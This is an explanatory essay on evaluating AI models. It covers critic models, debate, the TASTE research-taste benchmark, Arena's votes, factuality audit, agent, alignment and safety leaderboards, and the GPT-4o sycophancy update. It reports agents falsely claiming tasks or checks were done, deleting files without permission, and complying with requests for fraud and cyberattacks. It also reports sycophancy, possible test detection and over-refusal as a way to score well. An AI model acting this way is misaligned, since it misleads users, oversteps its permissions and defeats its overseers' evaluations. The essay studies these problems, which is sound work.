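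Giving contractors CriticGPT's draft improved the balance between comprehensiveness and false claims. They often deleted some of the draft's comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and had fewer false claims than CriticGPT's. They resembled the overseers in the earlier example who recognize some of the false reports but not all.

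McAleese and colleagues came closest to measuring the overseer's verdict when they tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

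At most part of the 18-point difference is a gain in accuracy. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so they were more likely to be faulty whether or not anyone saw the critique. Some contractors may also have believed a critique that was wrong. An evaluator could separate these effects by having contractors rate the flagged answers both with and without the critique, and having experts label a sample. The 24% also means that contractors did not confirm a serious problem in about three quarters of the answers CriticGPT flagged.

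An even better test would train one assistant on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, then compare the code they write. McAleese and colleagues found this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the critic gives all the contractors the same new bias.

### Debaters who win and judges who are right

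In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. The evaluator can count how often each debater wins and, if the right answers are known, how often the judge is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that judges answering questions about short stories they had not read were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

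The two measures don't have to rise together. Suppose a debater defends the right answer in half its debates and a wrong answer in the other half. If it wins a share c of the first half and a share w of the second, then

win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge's accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

When a critic's win rate rises, the judge's accuracy also rises if the extra wins come from arguing for the right answer, but falls if they come from arguing for the wrong one.

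| Debater | Wins with the right answer | Wins with a wrong answer | Win rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| Q | 70% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| R | 90% | 80% | 85% | 55% |

The result from Khan and colleagues is therefore an empirical finding about their setting, where skill in arguing helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one, plausibly because the story contained more evidence for the right answer. McAleese and colleagues call this multiple-choice setting a toy one that was valuable for early research, and argue that researchers must now test such methods on more realistic tasks.

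In a later experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people approved more of a model's wrong answers about long texts after its preference training, which limits the finding further. The experiment shows that an evaluator can't use a debater's win rate as a substitute for the judge's accuracy. It doesn't refute debate, because no opponent was present to point out the model's invented evidence. Evaluators can report wins with right and wrong answers separately without running extra debates.

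### Models as judges of research proposals

Planted bugs provide reference labels for code, and known answers provide them for reading questions, but nobody has such labels for whether a research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses the preferences of experienced researchers instead. The benchmark tests whether a model, shown two proposals for AI safety experiments, picks the one the researchers preferred. A model that did this well could criticize research plans before anyone spent months on them.

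Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, when a researcher reported strong confidence in a judgment, it matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Rereading the proposals could not settle these disagreements.

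For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human performance. For many pairs, this estimate combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. People would presumably agree less on a typical pair, because at least one researcher found the choice clear in every benchmark pair.

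Models from eight developers scored between about 41% and 60%. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% with long reasoning and 48% with brief reasoning.

### What 92 pairs can distinguish

A model that guesses on 92 independent pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5's score is at the upper edge of that range. A single guessing model would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, but Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best of them would have reached 60% about half the time.

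Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. When it scored each proposal separately, longer reasoning also raised its agreement with the labels, from 46% to 58%. But this test used the same pairs, so it isn't independent confirmation. The evidence is stronger for the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate, which has a 95% interval of about 4 to 30 points.

These calculations treat the 92 pairs as independent, but the pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so the true intervals are wider. A model that misjudges one proposal could lose up to ten pairs, or 11 percentage points, which is more than Fable 5's lead over chance.

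The table gives the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of showing that a model is better than guessing.

| Model's true agreement with the labels | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 77% | about 25 |

TASTE is large enough to identify a model that judges proposals as well as the researchers do, but too small to rank current models. Two models whose errors are unrelated would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

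Another test of research taste, TasteVal, may measure a different skill. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on it, but adds that the test may be more about experimental design and that leaked answers may have raised the score. A model could be good at planning an experiment but poor at predicting which projects safety researchers will think important.

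### What the labels reward

Some of the models' errors followed a pattern involving pairs of proposals written for the same question, which made up 18 of the 92 pairs. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that this decided 42% of their choices on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. Since its overall score was 60%, it must have agreed on only about four of the other 18.

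When the researchers hid the question, the models' agreement on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, which is only about three pairs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the disagreement seems to come more from a difference in criteria than from a lack of ability. The models seem to have rewarded proposals for doing what the question asked, which is sensible in most other settings.

The labels have weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models had done little reasoning and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule, which gave researchers 150 minutes for 15 proposals. A funder or supervisor would normally take longer, and might check whether someone had already done the work. Such checks seem to matter, because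 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose when one person didn't know of relevant earlier work.

With more time, researchers would choose more carefully, but their labels would still record what they expect to be valuable. To find out which proposals lead to good research, someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair. An easier experiment would measure how much a model's criticism improves researchers' accuracy. Researchers would choose between proposals for completed but unpublished projects, with and without the criticism, and the evaluator would compare their choices with the projects' results.

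## What votes on assistants reveal and miss

Visitors to Arena write a prompt and vote for one of two answers. Because the prompt is their own, they can quickly tell which answer they prefer, such as which of two drafts of a polite email to a landlord they would rather send. They don't know which model wrote which answer, so a company's reputation shouldn't sway them. Most prompts are also new, so developers can't train a model on the exact questions, as they could with a published benchmark. These votes are probably the best public evidence of which answers people like on their own prompts, but they can't reflect differences that voters don't notice.

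### Checking the facts

Arena's factuality study of July 2026 found only a weak correlation between preference and accuracy, which gives some idea of how much inaccuracy voters overlook or forgive. Arena sampled comparisons at random and split each answer into individual claims. It kept the claims that a web search could settle, such as one about a default setting in a programming library, and dropped opinions and fiction. Search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these estimates to match a set of claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability won the "factuality battle".

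| | Text Arena | Search Arena (models with web search) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | over 1.3 million | over 700,000 |
| Comparisons audited | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Comparisons with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Average number of claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

At these rates, an average answer contains about 0.65 false claims in Text Arena and about 1.1 in Search Arena, so voters often have to choose between two answers that both contain errors. However, the search agents may have labeled some true claims as false. If they reject 3% of true claims, these mistakes account for about a fifth of the "false" labels in Text Arena, and they probably affect models that make obscure claims the most.

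The size of a factuality win depends on the gap between the two averages, p_A and p_B:

A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^−((p_A − p_B)/T))

Arena chose the constant T so that these results vary as much as human votes do. With T at 0.05, for example, a 5-percentage-point lead for A counts as 73% of a win, and a 15-point lead counts as 95%.

Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to the votes and the factuality results together. Apart from a small penalty on extreme scores, the fit maximizes

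(1 − w) × log-likelihood of the votes + w × log-likelihood of the factuality results

where w is 0.25 by default. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B but averages only 35% on factuality. If both terms cover the same comparisons, the fitted win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 54%, and A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 26. A would fall behind only if its factuality result were below 20%. If A won just 52% of the votes, anything below 44% would put it behind, so the audit matters most between close rivals.

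Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that giving accuracy a weight of 25% keeps inaccurate models from scoring high while still letting people's preferences affect the score. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about how much accuracy matters that the data can't provide. A hospital, for example, would presumably want a higher weight than someone planning a birthday party.

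As the weight on factuality rose, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models went up or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models went down or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open-source models also fell, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a Tencent preview model did not.

Newer models weren't always more accurate. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained the most factual Opus model until version 4.8, and the Gemini 2.5 models were still the most factual Geminis in July 2026. Nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time, but Arena found that only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate, so a developer couldn't have told from the votes alone whether accuracy was improving.

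### Models that make no claims

The factuality score never penalizes a model for making no checkable claims. When only one answer makes such claims, the result is a tie if they are mostly true and a win for the other answer if they are mostly false. Suppose a model never makes checkable claims, and its opponents' claims are mostly true in 90% of their answers. The model ties 90% of the time, wins the rest, and averages 55% on factuality.

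An accurate model can do better than a tie by answering when its opponent makes more errors. Staying vague therefore mainly helps models that are likely to be the less accurate of the two. If voters penalize vagueness by choosing the vague answers only 30% of the time, the vague model's combined result is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 55%, or about 36%, and it ranks low.

Voters can't penalize an omission they don't notice, though. An answer about a medicine might leave out a dangerous interaction with alcohol. If all its claims are true, it still gets a perfect factuality score, and a reader who has never heard of the interaction may prefer it because it's shorter. Averaging also penalizes thorough answers. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim, but Arena acknowledges that most people would want the first unless the stakes were extremely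 high.

Arena presents the audit as a more direct check than style control, its regression that adjusts for length and formatting, because the audit checks for errors. Neither correction replaces the other, because style control doesn't detect errors in a plain answer, and the audit doesn't adjust for the votes a confident tone may win for an answer with no false claims.

### When developers aim for votes

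In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported a second-place Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The Maverick that people could download was a different version, which ranked 32nd when it later got its own entry. LMArena, as the site was then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized for human preference, and published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emoji.

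The drop from 2nd to 32nd suggests that tuning a model for conversation can win it many votes. Because the two ranks belong to different models, the drop doesn't measure how much voters overrated either one. Anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the 2nd-place score was relying on the other model's result.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's rules made such tuning easier for large companies. Developers could test unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they trained a small model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard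 from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena replied that any developer could submit versions for testing and that some chose to submit more. It pointed out that the training experiment did not measure human votes, because Arena-Hard uses a model as judge. It also objected that Singh and colleagues' simulations treated different models as equally good. Finally, it argued that helping developers find the version people like best benefits users.

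A calculation helps separate the two sides' claims about private testing. Suppose a company tests 27 versions that voters like equally, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average, by luck. If the company releases that version and Arena scores it again on new votes, that advantage disappears.

If the versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will score about 45 points above the company's average version. About 36 of those points are real, and the other 9 are luck that would disappear with new votes. LMArena is right that voters prefer the winning version. But a company that can test 27 versions gains an advantage over one that can test two, and votes can't show whether the 36 points come from more helpful answers or from more emoji.

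Companies can also train on the votes directly. Arena reported in October 2026 that it had trained image models on five million of its own votes, together with rewards based on an explicit rubric. This lifted one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. The higher rank is weak evidence that the images improved, though they may well have, because the model was trained to satisfy the same preferences that the leaderboard measures. An independent check, such as whether the images contain the objects requested in the prompt, would be more informative.

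A dishonest voter who recognizes a model from its answers can also vote for it every time it appears.

Arena has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million. The service gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on users' feedback, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). This doesn't show that payment affects anyone's rank, but it does mean that some companies can buy more detailed information about what voters reward.

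### The GPT-4o update

A company can run into the same problem without trying to climb a leaderboard. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

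Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small share of users. In such tests it looks at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the model. The results looked favourable, as did the company's automated evaluations. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

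The people in that test were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, so their feedback came from an even more natural setting than Arena's. It still didn't reveal the problem, probably because people tend to like agreement, as the studies of sycophancy found, and because some of the harm builds up over many conversations, while each rating concerns one answer. For example, someone who is told every evening that their family is treating them unfairly might give each reply a thumbs-up.

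The testers' unease was better evidence than the users' approval here, but a few experts' impressions should not always override a large test's results. OpenAI could have followed up on the testers' impression by showing both versions a set of bad plans, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, and counting how often each one encouraged the user.

### Why agents need a different measure

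Arena's factuality study leaves out false claims an agent makes about its own work, because detecting them requires the session record.

Reading that record would take a voter a lot of patience. Arena reports that in one week, sessions on its site averaged about 16.5 tool calls, in which the agent runs a command, writes a file or searches the web. In about 8% of sessions, the model had to process at least a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in the final turn. To compare two agents properly, a voter would have to read two such records. The agents might also end up doing different tasks, because people correct an agent as it works and would correct each one differently.

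When Arena launched its agent leaderboard in June 2026, it therefore dropped pairwise votes. The site assigns a model at random to each session and measures what happens. A model's "net improvement" on a given measure is

average outcome with this model − average outcome over all models, each counted equally

Suppose model A runs 8,000 sessions and succeeds in 70% of them, while model B runs 2,000 and succeeds in 50%. Counting each model equally gives an average of 60%, so A's net improvement is +10 percentage points and B's is −10. Counting each session equally would raise the average to 66% and shrink A's net improvement to +4 points, only because A ran more sessions.

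Random assignment makes this comparison much stronger than one in which users choose their own model. If experienced programmers picked A and beginners picked B, A might succeed more often because its users gave clearer instructions. Transluce warned of this problem in its study of coding agents, where the rates for different models were not comparable because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

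Net improvement is still a relative score. As with a rating whose average is set to zero, a model's score could fall when stronger models were added, until Arena tied the scores to a set of established models.

The June leaderboard averaged five measures:

| Measure | What counts | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for a task | The user may not notice a failure |
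| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | A flattering agent may get more praise |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | It covers only tasks in which the user corrected something |
| Recovery from errors | How many more commands the agent runs after a failed one until a command works | A trivial command that works can end the count |
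| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | It says nothing about what the agent does with real tools |

The first three still depend on what a user notices, so they share much of the weakness of votes. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff will probably click approve, which would raise the agent's score for confirmed success, whereas an agent that admitted the gap might get a complaint.

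Steerability has another problem that random assignment doesn't solve. Suppose agent A makes 100 small slips and 20 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks. The user corrects all of them, and A fixes 95 of the slips and 5 of the serious mistakes, a success rate of 83%. Agent B makes the same 20 serious mistakes and also fixes 5, but makes no small slips. Its success rate is 25%. B is clearly the better agent, yet it looks much harder to steer. Random assignment gives the agents similar users and tasks, but the measure covers only their mistakes, which aren't similar. Counting unresolved mistakes per 1,000 tasks would avoid this problem, since A leaves 20 and B leaves 15.

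Averaging the measures also hides which of them decided the order. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, combines task completion, praise, steerability and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 1,487 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came third with 1,329. On task completion alone, Sonnet scored slightly higher, with 1,346 to Fable's 1,338. Fable's overall lead of 158 points must come from the other measures or from how the index scales them. Someone who cares mostly about task completion might compare costs instead, since the median cost per task was $33.11 for Fable and $8.38 for Sonnet.

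### The Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena added an index meant to measure conduct directly. It covers 27 models and 90,000 real agent sessions. It looks for three kinds of failure, which IT之家 lists:

- Unauthorized action: the agent does something the user didn't ask for.
- False attribution: the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- Deceptive completion: the agent falsely reports that it has finished a task.

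Arena says the failures it found included agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that they had not run. A measure of conduct can record an unauthorized deletion even if the user was very happy with the result.

Arena reports that newer generations of models did better and that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring. IT之家 reports that OpenAI models took several of the top places on the preliminary list, with Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

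Models can rank differently on performance and conduct. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Opus 5.5 led with a net improvement of 20.35%, against 13.72% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus ranked sixth of 27 on conduct, which is still high, so its two ranks are not far apart. The boards may also cover different weeks and settings.

The index has to turn three failure rates into one number, and the weights can decide who wins. Consider two imaginary agents.

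| | Unauthorized action | False attribution | Deceptive completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.5% | 6% | 4% |
| Agent Y | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |

If every failure counts equally, Y is better, with 7.5 failures per 100 sessions against 10.5 for X. If an unauthorized action counts more than three times as much as either of the other failures, X is better. A company that lets an agent work on its customer database would probably choose X, and a student who wants accurate references would choose Y. Neither could make that choice from the index alone, so buyers need the separate rates.

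Even the separate rates don't show how serious the failures were, because creating an extra file and deleting a folder of family photographs both count as unauthorized actions. Serious failures are also too rare to rank models by in a sample of this size. There were 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model. If one model causes serious damage once in 1,000 sessions and another does so twice, the expected counts are about 3 and 7, and chance could easily reverse the order. For a failure that occurs in 1% of sessions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.7% to 1.4%, which is precise enough to separate good models from bad ones but not models with similar rates.

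People are unlikely to have read 90,000 sessions, so the rates almost certainly depend on a model's labels. This can matter a lot. In the studies of coding sessions, a second pass by the same model threw out nearly half the episodes that the first had found. Errors that affect every agent equally would leave the order mostly intact, but a labelling model may judge agents less strictly if they come from its own family or explain themselves well. A deletion is easy to label when the agent writes "I deleted the old logs to free up space", but the labeller may miss one inside a long script. Experts could test for both problems by labelling a sample for each model without knowing which model it was.

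Who the users are also seems to matter, since the rates in Transluce's two collections of sessions are very different. People who come to Arena to try out an agent may give it less access to valuable files than a company would, and may check its work less carefully than they would at their jobs. If Arena assigns models to these sessions at random, as it does on its main agent leaderboard, the ranking should be fair for its own users, but the rates may not apply elsewhere.

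### Dangerous requests

Most people never ask an agent to do anything dangerous, so ordinary sessions provide little evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous request. In December 2026 Arena released a preview of a safety leaderboard that tests this separately, which the Chinese news site ifeng described in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 requests that an agent should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models then judged whether the agent had helped.

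On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small (from the US company Thinking Machines), 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Differences this large would be hard to explain by labelling errors alone. Unlike a rating, these rates also give a buyer an estimate of how often an agent will do what it should refuse.

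On average, agents carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once in five runs, and M3.1 Flash carried out 68.3%. The rise seems to come mostly from having five chances instead of one, since nobody pressed the agents after a refusal, though 凤凰网科技 interprets it as their defences weakening with repetition. If M3.1 Flash had an independent 44.2% chance of complying with each request on every run, it would have complied at least once with 95% of them. It refused almost a third of the requests all five times, so it must have complied with some of the others quite regularly. Its overall rate therefore depends heavily on which 735 requests Arena chose. Agents complied more often with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), so a different mixture would have changed the average.

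When an agent's first move was to use a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by writing a reply. An agent that is going to refuse will usually start by writing the refusal, so the first move may only reflect what the agent was already likely to do. The difference therefore doesn't show that making agents write first would make them safer. To test that, someone would have to require a written reply before the first tool call in half the runs and compare the results.

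In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after using a tool. A voter who read the final reply would see only the refusal. The tool use may have been harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, or it may have been part of the attack. The session record can show which it was.

Arena acknowledges that the preview has limits. It leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test in the same way, and it can't show what an agent would do if a person argued with it. A model might also behave better because it detects that the sandbox is a test. When Arena announced its funding in October, it similarly argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested. Real sessions are less prone to this problem, but they contain few dangerous requests, and it would be wrong to let an agent commit real fraud as a test.

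An agent can also get a low compliance rate by refusing too much. One that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on these 735. The factuality ranking balances silence against votes, but the compliance rate on dangerous requests has nothing to offset refusals. The evaluator could add harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a shop owner asking for an example of a scam email to train the staff, and report how often each agent refuses them.
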